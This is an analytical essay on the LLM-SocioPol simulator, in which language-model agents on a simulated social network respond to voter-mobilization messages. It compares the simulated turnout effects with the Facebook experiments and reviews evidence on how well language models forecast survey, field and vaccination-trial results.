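Other simulated users wrote these posts. In every round, the program picks a fixed fraction of the active users and prompts each to write something that suits their persona, their interests and, where relevant, current politics. One of the posts User 16 liked in round 13 ended "Every vote counts in shaping our future." Users in the run without a mobilization message therefore still read encouragement to vote, which reduces the effect the message can add. On the other hand, the message appears alongside only five posts. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulator with feeds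 of 40 real Twitter/X posts, where any single item makes up much less of what an agent reads.

The designers also use the prompt to instruct User 16 to strongly prefer likes to replies, and to be more likely to engage with posts that are high in the feed, that come from people he follows, or that those people have engaged with. Because of these instructions, a finding that simulated users favour their friends' posts would not be evidence that real people do.

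Prompts that steer agents' behavior are common in these simulations. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 studies that used language-model societies, and had six models check the prompts for unnecessary steering. The models flagged 50.6% of them, though that figure is rough because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to object to harmless personality descriptions. A rerun of one simulation gives clearer evidence of steering. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias when they met fake news, and 56% of them ended up believing the news, compared with 33% when that sentence was removed.

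After the feed, the prompt gives the number of days left and the voting question: how likely is User 16, realistically, to vote, from 0 ("definitely will not") to 4 ("definitely will")? His previous answer of 2 appears twice in the prompt, and the reply instructions require the number to reflect his stance, "Slight center-left, rarely votes". These reminders are the same with or without a mobilization message, so they cannot create a difference between the two conditions, but they can shrink one by making it harder for a message to move anyone away from the assigned habit.

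User 16's reply is a block of machine-readable text. He likes the first two posts, ignores the other three, follows and unfollows nobody, and stays at 2. He chooses to come back in three rounds, from an allowed range of zero to six, and the program randomly adjusts that number. Users who enjoy their feeds can return sooner, and those in a treatment group who do see the message more often.

### From stated likelihood to vote

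On election day the program sends one last prompt. It repeats User 16's traits, his stance and his most recent likelihood of voting, which is still 2. The prompt asks for a 1 if he voted or a 0 if he did not, and he answers 0.

Shirani and Bayati say this decision combines the user's past likelihoods, exposure to the message, stance and demographics. In the sample prompt, however, the only trace of the campaign is User 16's last answer on the five-point scale. The prompt contains no posts, message or earlier answers. Since his traits and stance are the same in every scenario, a message can change his vote only by changing that last answer, apart from random variation in the model's replies.

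This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Shirani and Bayati observe that effects on turnout look much like effects on intentions, and suggest that stated intentions are a reliable proxy for voting. But their simulator makes a large difference between the two unlikely, because the final question asks the model to consider the stated likelihood of voting. The gap between clicks and recorded votes on Facebook suggests that real people's actions differ more from their intentions. Unlike User 16, they can forget the date, get stuck at work or discover that they aren't registered.

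### The two messages

The informational message reads, "VOTE OR BE SILENCED! One ballot = one voice. Use yours." The social message adds a count of users who say they are likely to vote, the ID numbers of up to six users the recipient follows who plan to vote, and the question "Will you?" In User 16's version, the count is 14,625, and two of the six users listed are on his list of close friends.

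Shirani and Bayati modelled both on the Facebook messages, but there are several differences.

| | Facebook, 2010 | LLM-SocioPol |
|---|---|---|
| Basic content | Election-day reminder, polling-place link, "I Voted" button | Slogan about being silenced |
| Count of other voters | In both messages | In the social message only |
| Friends | Pictures of up to six who said they had voted | ID numbers of up to six who plan to vote |
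| Position | Top of the News Feed | Directly above the question about voting |
| Timing | Election day | Every login after treatment begins |

The count matters most for comparing the two messages. On Facebook, the messages differed only in whether they showed friends' faces. In the simulator, they differ in the count, the names and the closing question, and the standard scenarios cannot separate the effects of these three differences. Another run with the count but no names would help.

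Placing the messages just before the voting question is likely to inflate the effect of both. A simulated user's prompt contains an appeal to vote followed immediately by a request to rate the likelihood of voting, so a model inclined to oblige would give a higher number. A Facebook user could scroll past the banner and was not then asked how likely they were to vote. Repeated exposure adds to the problem. Each repetition of the experiment takes more than 600,000 model calls across five runs and 20,000 users, or about six calls per user per run. A user treated from the start would therefore see the message several times, whereas Facebook showed it on a single day.

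The design also limits how a message can spread. Under the social message, a user who decides to vote can be listed by number in the messages that treated followers receive. Untreated users see no such list, so a friend's message can affect them only through posts, likes and replies. Shirani and Bayati list persona, interests and current topics as inputs to the prompts for writing posts, but they do not list the mobilization message. A user who has become keener to vote may therefore keep posting about unrelated topics, such as wellness, and pass on little of the message's effect.

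### Scenarios, repetitions and cost

Each repetition begins with 15 warm-up rounds without any message, so that login patterns and the supply of posts can settle. The simulation then runs under five scenarios:

- nobody gets a message;
- everybody gets the informational message;
- everybody gets the social message;
- the informational message reaches 20%, then 40%, then 80% of users, in three blocks of ten rounds;
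- the social message reaches users on the same schedule.

In the last two scenarios, users keep receiving the message once they have started. These staggered rollouts imitate an experiment a real platform could run, while the first three scenarios supply the total effect. The combination reflects the group's interest in statistical methods. In *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?*, Shirani, Luo and colleagues (2025) had already built a platform of thousands of AI agents as one of six test environments in which researchers know the right answer.

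The simulated population is somewhat small for measuring effects the size of Facebook's. The turnout results cover 19,785 users, so an effect of 0.39 percentage points would be 77 votes. At the end of a rollout, about 15,800 users are treated and 4,000 are not. If half of them vote, the difference in turnout between the groups has a standard error of about 0.9 points, more than twice that effect. Comparing two whole runs is less noisy because the same users appear in both.

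Shirani and Bayati repeat the experiment five times, varying which model each user gets, the random part of the login times, and which users are treated. The repeats measure how much the results depend on chance within one simulated society, but they don't test the effect of changing the slogan, the pairing of traits and accounts, or the model used to predict who votes, any of which could matter more.

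A single run uses 128 processor cores for about 30 hours, so running five scenarios once takes about 19,200 core-hours. The paper's introduction gives this number as the total for all five repetitions, but by this arithmetic they would take about 96,000. The whole study made over 3 million calls to OpenAI's models.

### Older models with explicit rules

Political scientists simulated turnout with simple rules long before language models. In *Turnout in a Small World*, Fowler (2005) placed up to 100,000 citizens in a network of tight groups joined by a few long-distance ties, and gave each an initial decision to vote or abstain. The program then picked citizens one at a time to talk to a neighbour. In the main version, the citizen had about a 5% chance of copying the neighbour's current choice.

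To measure one citizen's effect on others, Fowler makes her immune to everyone else's influence and runs the election twice, once with her voting and once with her abstaining. In a network resembling those in a survey from Indianapolis and St. Louis, her decision to vote changed the decisions of about three other people on average. Bond and colleagues later noted that this was similar to their own estimate for Facebook.

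The 5% rate is an explicit assumption. Fowler chose it because it produced the same correlation in turnout between acquaintances as the survey, 0.23. If acquaintances vote alike partly because they have similar incomes or educations, the true rate is lower and the cascades are smaller. Anyone who doubts the 5% can change it and run the model again, whereas LLM-SocioPol has no equivalent number to change.

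Under Fowler's rule, abstaining also spreads as easily as voting. In LLM-SocioPol, however, the social message names only people who plan to vote, so a user whose friends mostly intend to stay at home sees a shorter list and is never told about those friends' plans.

Simulations with explicit rules can still produce different results. In *Cascade or echo chamber?*, Edmonds, Fieldhouse and Lessard-Phillips (2016) deliberately built a much more complicated model and concluded that cascades are smaller than earlier work had suggested. According to *A Complex Model of Voter Turnout*, the CoMSES page that hosts the code, the model combines many kinds of evidence about why people vote and runs many social processes at once. This makes it harder to tell which process shrinks the cascades, but a sceptic can find out by switching them off one at a time.

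## How the simulated results compare with the Facebook experiments

The social message raised turnout more than the informational one both in the LLM-SocioPol simulator and on Facebook, but the simulated effects differed in size from those on Facebook. The table compares the averages from Shirani and Bayati's five repetitions with the estimates of Bond and colleagues for 2010 and Jones and colleagues for 2012.

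| | Simulated | Simulated, divided by ten | Facebook 2010 | Facebook 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the social message (pp) | 3.9 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Spillover (pp) | 1.7 | 0.17 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Total effect (pp) | 5.6 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Spillover relative to direct effect | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Spillover as a share of the total | 30% | 30% | 82% | 67% |
| Informational message (pp) | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.00 | not tested |

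*The Facebook totals are sums of the two estimates above them. The ratio and share for 2010 come from the published vote totals. The simulated figure for the informational message compares everyone receiving it with no one receiving it.*

The simulated direct effect is far outside the Facebook interval of 0.06 to 0.72 pp. The informational message seems to fit better, because a comparison of treated and untreated users found a significant effect in only two of the five repetitions. However, if the message did nothing and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, two or more significant results would occur only about 2% of the time.

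Shirani and Bayati suggest that information alone may have a small effect that is hard to detect in experiments. Facebook's experiment could have detected an effect of 1.2 percentage points. Even if 30% of that were spillover, the remaining 0.8 points would be three times the standard error of the Facebook estimate. The simulator's own comparison is noisier, with a standard error of about 0.9 points, so it would miss an effect of 1.2 points more often than not.

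### Why one correction factor is not enough

Since the simulated direct effect is ten times too large, an obvious repair is to divide every simulated effect by ten. This fixes the direct effect but cannot change how the total divides between the message and the influence of friends. For any correction factor $k$,

$$\frac{1.7/k}{3.9/k+1.7/k}=\frac{1.7}{5.6}\approx 30\%$$

Dividing by ten also distorts the spillover, the only simulated effect that was about right. In percentage points, the simulated spillover almost equals the 2010 estimate, and it looks weak only beside the inflated direct effect. The division reduces the spillover to 0.17 points and the total effect to 0.56 points. A campaign that scaled the simulation down to be cautious would therefore estimate the message's total effect at about a quarter of the Facebook figure.

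Dividing the simulated direct effect and spillover by separate factors would reproduce the 2010 results, but two free factors can reproduce any two numbers. The 2010 factors would also fail in 2012, when the direct effect must be divided by 16 and the spillover by 3.4. Some of the difference between the two years' factors may be due to sampling error in the Facebook estimates, in which case the right factors are unknown for both years.

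Sampling error probably does not explain the whole difference in the ratio of the friend effect to the direct effect. Even with the 2010 friend effect at the bottom of its rough interval and the direct effect at the top, the ratio is about 0.6. The simulated ratio is 0.4, so friends' influence in the simulation is probably too weak relative to the message's, though it is unclear by how much.

### How much of the simulated spillover comes from friends

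Shirani and Bayati calculate the spillover of 1.7 points by taking the total effect from the run in which everyone received the message and subtracting the difference between treated and untreated users in the gradual rollout. But users were also exposed to the message for different lengths of time in these runs. When everyone was treated, users could see the message for 30 rounds. In the rollout, a quarter of the treated users could see it for 30 rounds, a quarter for 20, and half for only the last 10. If seeing the message repeatedly makes it more effective, turnout would be higher in the run where everyone was treated even if no user influenced another.

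For voting intentions, the effect of longer exposure could be mistaken for spillover. With the 0–4 answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the effect of giving everyone the social message grew from about 1.5 percentage points in the early rounds to about 4 by round 30. If it grew in a straight line, and only because users kept seeing the message, users with 10, 20 and 30 rounds of exposure would show effects of about 2.3, 3.2 and 4.0 points, and the average among treated users in the rollout would be 3.0. Subtracting that average from the 4-point effect of treating everyone would give a spillover of one point, even though none existed. Shirani and Bayati report a spillover of 1.4 points for intentions.

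They instead interpret the growth as a sign that influence spreads gradually through the network. Both processes would produce a rising curve, so the published results cannot separate them. Treating a random half of the users from the first round to the last would help distinguish the two, because those users would have the same exposure as users in the full run. For now, 1.7 points may overstate how much simulated users influence each other, and the true ratio may be below 0.4.

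### Why the direct effect is so large

Longer exposure can account for only part of the tenfold gap. Shirani and Bayati offer it as one explanation, since their users saw the message over 30 days and Facebook's users saw it on one. The growth in intentions partly supports this, but the effect was already about 1.5 points in the early rounds, roughly four times the Facebook effect on turnout.

Long campaigns on real social media also give little reason to expect such growth. The Acronym campaign of 2020 showed each person hundreds of advertisements without changing average turnout. *The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout* (Haenschen, 2023) tested prolonged exposure to advertisements about political issues among 871,479 people in Texas before the 2018 midterms and found no detectable overall effect. Neither campaign used reminders showing friends'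 faces, so these results don't settle how repeating the Facebook message would have worked.

The Facebook estimate may also be too low because, as Bond and colleagues point out, some users had already voted by absentee ballot or logged in too late to vote. Including these users lowers the average effect, but they would have to make up nine tenths of the sample to reduce a true effect of 3.9 points to a measured 0.39.

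Shirani and Bayati also note that other mobilization experiments found effects of roughly 1 to 10 points, a range that includes their own. The studies they cite include visits from canvassers and letters revealing neighbours' voting records, which are much more forceful than a banner. Online experiments are a better comparison. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan et al., 2024) describes earlier findings on digital campaigns and turnout as small, conditional or, more often, null. An effect of 3.9 points would therefore be extraordinary for a message on a website, even though it would be ordinary for door-to-door canvassing.

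The lack of distraction is a more convincing explanation. Simulated users are "fully focused on what they're seeing", as Shirani puts it in Kwok's article, while a real user may scroll on to a friend's post about a soccer game and forget the election. A message's position in a prompt can also strongly affect how a language model responds. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* inserted two news posts into the 40-post feeds that its agents read. News made up 7.6% of the agents' actions when those posts appeared at random positions and 40.8% when they appeared at or near the top. Doubling the number of inserted posts raised the share only to 12.0%.

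Real people also pay more attention to the top of a feed, so the result is not purely an artefact. But LLM-SocioPol puts its message in an even better position, immediately before the question about voting. Moving the message into the feed and asking about voting in a later call would show how much of the 3.9 points depends on this placement.

The simulator also reminds users of their earlier answers, whereas real voters get no such reminder. If the message moves someone from "might or might not vote" to "probably will vote", the next prompt repeats the new answer, and so does the prompt on election day. The gains can still shrink, since average intentions fell sharply in the last few days, and Shirani and Bayati cannot yet explain why.

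Finally, part of the simulated social message's advantage may come from its counter, which did little for real voters. In the sample message, the counter shows 14,625 users likely to vote, nearly three quarters of the simulated population. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which language models were more likely to revise an answer as the majority against it grew. On Facebook, the counter appeared in both the social and informational messages, yet the informational message had no detectable effect.

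### Why friends have so little influence

More exposure and fewer distractions cannot explain why the spillover is weak relative to the direct effect, because if anything they should have strengthened both. Influence has more time to spread over thirty days, and a simulated user who reads every line of a prompt also reads friends' posts.

The absence of offline contact is a better explanation for the weak spillover in the simulator. "If I see my wife vote, that means a lot to me," Shirani says in Kwok's article, and nothing like that happens in the simulator. On Facebook in 2010, close friends made up only 7% of friendships but accounted for all of the detectable spillover in votes. In 2012, feed stories about friends who had voted had no reliable effect on the people assigned to see them. In LLM-SocioPol, a friend's message can reach an untreated user only through posts, likes and replies,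 so weak spillover may be realistic for a purely online world, but it is still the wrong result for voters who share homes and workplaces.

Offline contact has no obvious connection to the inflated direct effect. It would also be hard to add to the simulator without deciding in advance how strong its effect should be. If the designers told a user that his wife had voted, and told the model that this mattered, the resulting spillover would reflect their own assumption.

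The online ties also carry less information than Facebook friendships. User 16's close friends appear in his prompt only as ID numbers, which give the language model little basis for treating user 3677 like a sister or a colleague.

By contrast, the prompt describes the user's own habits plainly (User 16 "rarely votes") and tells the model to base its answer on them. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave models profiles of 1,571 people from three surveys, covering their attitudes, behaviour and personal networks, and asked the models to answer questions about false claims as those people would. The simulated answers depended disproportionately on attitudes and behaviour and very little on networks, a pattern absent from the human answers. The study tested belief in rumours rather than voting, and used written descriptions of networks rather than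 posts from friends, but its result suggests that an explicit voting habit could outweigh weak signals from other users.

A fixed habit should also make users resist the message itself, so it cannot explain the inflated direct effect. It may reduce the spillover more than the direct effect because users can answer only in whole numbers from 0 to 4. An appeal placed just above the question may be enough to turn a 2 into a 3. A friend's post about community might make a real person slightly keener to vote, but a simulated user who has just been reminded that they answered 2 before can easily answer 2 again.

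### Stated intentions and votes

The social message had a direct effect of 3.9 points on turnout and 2.6 points on the last stated intentions, with spillovers of 1.7 and 1.4 points. This similarity is weak evidence for Shirani and Bayati's view that intentions are a reliable proxy for voting, because the election-day prompt repeats each user's last answer. The results also cover different users, since turnout was measured for all 19,785 but intentions only for the 3,719 to 3,898 who were active in the last round, about a fifth.

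Intending to vote and actually voting are much less closely linked among real voters. *What Does "Intending to Vote" Mean?* (Rogers and Aida, 2012) compared what people told interviewers before two elections with official records of whether they voted.

| | Said they would vote, and did | Said they would not vote, but did | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First election | 87% | 56% | 31 pp |
| Second election | 46% | 39% | 7 pp |

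These differences allow a rough estimate of how much turnout rises when more people say they will vote. Suppose a message persuades an extra 3.9% of people to say that they will vote, and that they then vote at the same rate as others who say so. Turnout would rise by 1.2 points in the first election and 0.3 in the second. The Facebook effect of 0.39 points falls between the two. The simulator's failure to separate saying one will vote from actually voting could therefore explain most of the inflated direct effect on its own. The estimate is only a guide, because people who say they will vote differ in many ways from people who say they won't, and changing someone's answer does not remove those differences.

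A discount for broken intentions would shrink the direct effect and the spillover together, so it would leave the ratio of 0.4 unchanged.

Treating intentions as votes may also misrepresent who turns out. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) found that actual voters were older and more partisan than actual nonvoters, whereas people who predicted they would vote differed little from those who predicted they would not. Past voting predicted turnout better than people's own predictions did, but LLM-SocioPol has no record of past voting.

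A more informative election-day prompt would leave out the last answer and include obstacles that stop real people from voting, such as a late shift or a missed registration deadline. The simulator could then at least produce a gap between intentions and votes, though researchers would still need real voting records to judge its size.

### Two messages in the right order

Shirani and Bayati describe their results as qualitatively consistent with the Facebook experiment. For the two messages, this means that the social one did better than the informational one. A random guess would get this order right half the time, and an informed guess would do better, because the simulated social message is the informational message plus a count, a list of names and a question. The five repetitions are not five independent tests, because they all use the same wording, population and family of models. A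 prompt that unfairly favours the social message would therefore favour it every time. Ranking five messages correctly would be much harder, since a random order has only a 1 in 120 chance of being entirely right.

Matching the lack of an informational effect is even weaker evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compare simulations with a rule that always predicts zero. To count as a match, the 90% interval for the error must fall within a margin chosen in advance. Given an estimated human effect $b$ with standard error $SE$, the rule passes if the margin is larger than

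$$|b|+1.645\times SE$$

A program that ignored the informational message on Facebook would pass with any margin above $0+1.645\times 0.28\approx 0.46$ points. No independent simulation could pass with a smaller margin, because the Facebook estimate is too imprecise. For the social message, the same program would pass with any margin above 0.67 points, while LLM-SocioPol misses the estimate by 3.5 points. A program that ignored both messages would come closer to both Facebook effects than LLM-SocioPol does, although it could not rank the messages by effect.

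A simulation can still be useful if it ranks treatments correctly. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated participants in three experiments on foreign policy. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones, and the researchers recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) adds that rankings from language models are coarser than they look, and that only comparisons with human data can show by how much. A simulator that can rank a social message against a slogan may be unable to rank two social messages, which is the comparison a campaign is more likely to need.

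LLM-SocioPol also gets the relative size of the message's direct effect and friends' influence wrong. According to the Facebook estimates, friends' influence produced more votes than the direct effect in both elections. In the simulator, the direct effect produced more than twice as many votes as friends' influence. A campaign relying on the simulator would therefore have much less reason to look for recipients with many close friends than one relying on the Facebook estimates.

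## How well language models predict responses to an intervention

LLM-SocioPol's direct effect was ten times too large, but that result comes from one simulator and one message. Other researchers have tested language models without a simulated network, on hundreds of experiments in which each participant reacts alone to a text, an offer or a policy. These tests help show whether the tenfold error is typical and whether models that predict what people say can also predict what they do.

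### Survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues ran the best-known test and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. The outcome is what respondents answer, and they don't have to act on it.

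To predict an effect, the researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, the text shown to one experimental group and the survey question, and had it estimate how that person would answer. They did this for a representative set of respondents in every group and compared the groups' estimated answers. If simulated respondents rate a policy at 3.4 out of 5 after reading an argument for it and at 3.1 without the argument, the predicted effect is 0.3.

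The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read during training, the correlation was 0.90. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for studies that nobody had published or posted by the training cutoff, so recall of published results does not explain the success. GPT-4 did about as well as pooled human forecasts.

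GPT-4 did much worse at predicting the size of effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that it estimated them at around twice their real size. If the factor were always two, halving the predictions would correct them. But halving LLM-SocioPol's direct effect would still leave about 2 percentage points, five times the Facebook estimate, so the usual exaggeration in survey experiments accounts for only a small part of its error.

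### The direction of field experiments

The main *Nature* archive contains only survey experiments. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions about what people do in ordinary settings, using 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. Their subjects ranged from job discrimination to household finance. Claude 3 Opus extracted 1,261 usable conclusions and wrote two false alternatives to each. For example, if the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that the two are unrelated. A GPT model then read a description of the experiment and picked one of the three conclusions, repeating the choice several times.

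The model picked the true conclusion 78% of the time. Random guessing would score 33%, but that is a weak baseline. Because of publication bias, "no relationship" will seldom be the true option, so a guesser who never chose it would be right about half the time. Using common sense about which direction is more plausible would raise that score.

The 78% also covers only the direction of effects. Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions, so a 30% rise in income after job training became a rise in income. The prediction "the Facebook message raises turnout" would therefore count as correct whether the forecaster expected a gain of 0.4 percentage points or 40.

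GPT's accuracy varied sharply around the average. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Repeating a question and checking that the answers agree is therefore a poor safeguard, because GPT was wrong on one in five of the conclusions where its answers were this consistent. The failures were concentrated in experiments on complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. That is a bad sign for predicting responses to mobilization messages, since some of the strongest, such as the letter listing which neighbours had voted, work through social norms.

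### High correlations and single trials

A model can predict well across many studies and still be useless for the one a campaign cares about. The table below compares five real effects from earlier field experiments with invented forecasts.

| Intervention | Real effect (pp) | Invented forecast (pp) | Forecast halved (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with neighbours' voting records, 2006 | 8.1 | 16 | 8 |
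| Letter with the household's own record, 2006 | 4.8 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Letter with the recipient's own record, 2014 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Facebook social message, 2010 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 |
| Online advertisements, 2020 | −0.1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The correlation between the forecasts and the real effects is 0.97. Halving the forecasts doesn't change the correlation, and it brings those for all three letters within 0.3 points of the real effects. But the halved forecast for the Facebook message is still off by 1.6 points, while a forecast of no effect would be off by only 0.4. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the two strong letters. Among the other three interventions, the correlation is −0.54, and the weakest letter had the lowest forecast of the three but the largest real effect.

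The same point holds for the correlation that Hewitt and colleagues reported. Suppose someone has rescaled a set of forecasts in the best possible way, so that no systematic exaggeration remains. The spread of the remaining errors is then

$$\text{SD of errors} = \text{SD of real effects}\times\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values vary, and $r$ is the correlation. With $r=0.85$, the errors are 53% as widely spread as the effects. If real effects had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across studies, the forecasts would typically miss by about 2 points. Some of that would be noise in the experiments rather than a fault of the model, but 2 points is five times the Facebook effect.

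Megastudies, which test many interventions at once on the same outcome, are closer to a campaign's choice between messages. For 15 of them, with 606 effects, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues found lower correlations between predicted and measured effects than in the main archive, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that interventions aimed at the same outcome differ less in their effects than experiments on unrelated subjects do, which makes them harder to rank. A campaign without a better forecaster might still gain from the model, and Bickley reports that combining its predictions with human ones beat either alone.

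*This human study did not involve human subjects* uses the term "validate-then-simulate" for the habit of trusting a simulation of a new experiment because the model did well on related ones. Two vaccination trials show that this can fail badly.

### Simulating two vaccination trials

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated the participants in two completed trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, to find out what a language model can predict about a particular intervention in a particular population.

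In 2021, the Swedish trial assigned 8,286 adults aged 18 to 49 to a control group or one of five treatments. One treatment was a payment of 200 kronor, about $24, for getting vaccinated. Three were nudges: an information quiz, an exercise in finding arguments, and a prompt about the social impact of vaccination. The fifth treatment group received no reminders. National registers recorded who had a first dose within 30 days of becoming eligible.

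In Ghana, researchers randomised treatment by village, with a sample of 3,075 people from 234 villages. Participants watched a 45-second video containing a placebo, a health message, or an offer of about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated within six weeks. The researchers used district health records to confirm vaccinations.

For every participant, a model read a description of the trial, the person's questionnaire answers and the assigned treatment, and returned a probability of vaccination. Batistoni and colleagues then estimated the simulated effects with each trial's own statistical method. They compared four ways of preparing the models:

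- no further training;
- fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, on a corpus of eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, with 87,680 records in all;
- fine-tuning on a pilot, a random 20% of the trial itself;
- fine-tuning on the corpus and then on the pilot.

The researchers used all four preparations on four models with downloadable weights, a smaller and a larger version each of OLMo 2 and Qwen3. They tested GPT-4o only without further training. They kept 60% of each trial out of all training and used it to measure the real effects for comparison.

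| Basis of the forecast | Payment in Sweden | Error over five Swedish effects | $3 offer in Ghana | Error over three Ghanaian effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Real effect* | *4.7* | – | *13.3* | – |
| No further training | 0.2, 0.5, 5.7, 8.4 | 2.3 to 24.7 | 4.2, −39.2, −34.9, 11.2 | 2.0 to 44.5 |
| Corpus | 8.1, 45.1, 20.0, −5.0 | 8.0 to 19.1 | −13.0, 3.7, −2.9, 13.5 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Pilot | 1.6, 1.6, 2.5, 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 1.8, 6.4, 4.8, 6.6 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
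| Corpus, then pilot | 0.9, 0.9, 4.1, 3.2 | 1.3 to 3.3 | 5.2, 3.5, 7.6, 10.7 | 3.8 to 8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimate, no model | 2.6 | 1.7 | 22.4 | 11.9 |
| "No effect", no model | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 10.2 |

*All figures are in percentage points. The four predictions in a cell come from OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 32B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, in that order. The error is the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight.*

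### Forecasts without data from the trial

After training on the corpus, the four models predicted that the Swedish payment would have an effect of 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points. The actual effect was 4.7. No single correction factor can fix these predictions, because they disagree about the sign. The Swedish nudges are more like a message on a website than the payment is, but the models predicted their effects no better. All three nudges had actual effects below one point, none distinguishable from zero, while the corpus-trained predictions ranged from −26 to +20.

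Predicted vaccination rates within each group were off by as much as 75 percentage points. Without further training, the smaller OLMo 2 predicted that about 2% of Swedish participants would get vaccinated, but more than 70% did. Because it predicted 2% in every group, it also predicted almost no treatment effect, which gave it the smallest error on treatment effects of any untuned model in Sweden. A model can therefore predict treatment effects with less error than other models even when its predicted vaccination rates are far too low.

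Batistoni and colleagues traced the erratic effects to the wording of the treatments. Wording alone explained 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions for three of the four corpus-trained models, while the treatment explained 0.2% of the variation in who got vaccinated among the real participants. The models had learned little from the corpus beyond its average vaccination rate of 30%.

This corpus also gave the models little to learn from, because it included only two cash incentives with records of actual behaviour. One raised vaccination by 1 point, and the other appeared to lower it by 14 because of a labelling error that the researchers found after the runs. A better corpus might help more. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 210 survey experiments and improved their predictions of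 the distribution of answers in studies outside the training set. That is encouraging for surveys, but a model can get better at predicting the distribution of answers without getting better at predicting the difference between two groups.

GPT-4o predicted a Swedish payment effect of 4.2 points, which matches the published paper rather than the 4.7 in the comparison sample. OpenAI trained the model after the paper appeared, so its training data may have included the result. Its other predictions were less accurate. It predicted an effect of 5.7 points for the social-impact prompt, larger than its estimate for the payment, but the actual effect was 0.1 points and not detectable. In Ghana, it predicted that the $3 offer would lower vaccination by 5.5 points. The larger Qwen3 model got close to all three Ghanaian effects, but its training data may also have included that trial's results, and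 outsiders cannot check because the data are not public.

### Models that copied the pilot

Fine-tuning on the pilot brought most of the predicted vaccination rates within sampling error of the real ones and ended the large swings in the predicted effects. But the models now reproduced the pilot's effects. In Sweden, vaccination among the pilot's paid participants was 1.6 percentage points higher than in its control group, and the pilot-trained models predicted an effect of between 1.6 and 2.8 points for everybody else, when the real effect was 4.7 points.

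A pilot of this size could hardly have given them a better estimate. It had 1,657 people in six groups, or roughly 276 per group. With vaccination rates above 70%, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so chance alone could make a true effect of 4.7 points look like zero or twice its size.

The Ghanaian pilot was noisier still, because people in the same village tended to make the same choice and each group had only ten or eleven villages. The $10 offer appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, but raised it by 11.2 points in the comparison sample. The prompts included village names, and the models trained on the pilot learned to associate these chance differences with those names. They reproduced the differences for the pilot villages but predicted much smaller ones for villages they had not seen. The smaller predictions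 made the forecasts look better, because the pilot's own estimates were worse than a forecast of no effect.

Models trained on pilot data did not predict measurably better than a forecast of no effect. In Sweden, the no-effect forecast had an error of 2.3 points, the same as the best pilot-trained model. In Ghana, its error was 10.2 points, and some pilot-trained models had smaller errors while others had larger ones. Training on the corpus first brought the Ghanaian errors below 10.2 points, but the difference could be due to chance.

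These comparisons cannot rule out that the fine-tuned models have some predictive skill. The measured effects are estimates, and Batistoni and colleagues calculate that even a forecaster who knew the true effects could be off by up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana because of sampling noise alone. A tie with the zero forecast therefore means that the trials could not detect any skill. The evidence of copying is stronger, because it rests on how closely the predictions follow the pilot across all eight treatments. The researchers also compared each fine-tuned model with an ordinary regression trained on the same data. In 72 comparisons, the language model was more accurate once and less accurate 26 times, with no clear difference in the rest.

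Two vaccination trials are limited evidence, and the models were far from the strongest available when the results appeared in December 2026. GPT-4o dates from May 2024. A newer model might predict the effects better, but it could not find an effect in pilot data if the pilot was too small to show it.

### Asking for the effect itself

More recent evidence is more favourable to language models. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026) tested models on 39 papers whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' training had ended. The models forecast 889 treatment effects from the researchers' preregistered plans. The best model had a median error of 0.054 standard deviations and did substantially better than a forecast of no effect, the benchmark that Batistoni's tuned models failed to beat. It also beat a forecast that every effect would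 equal the average in the other papers.

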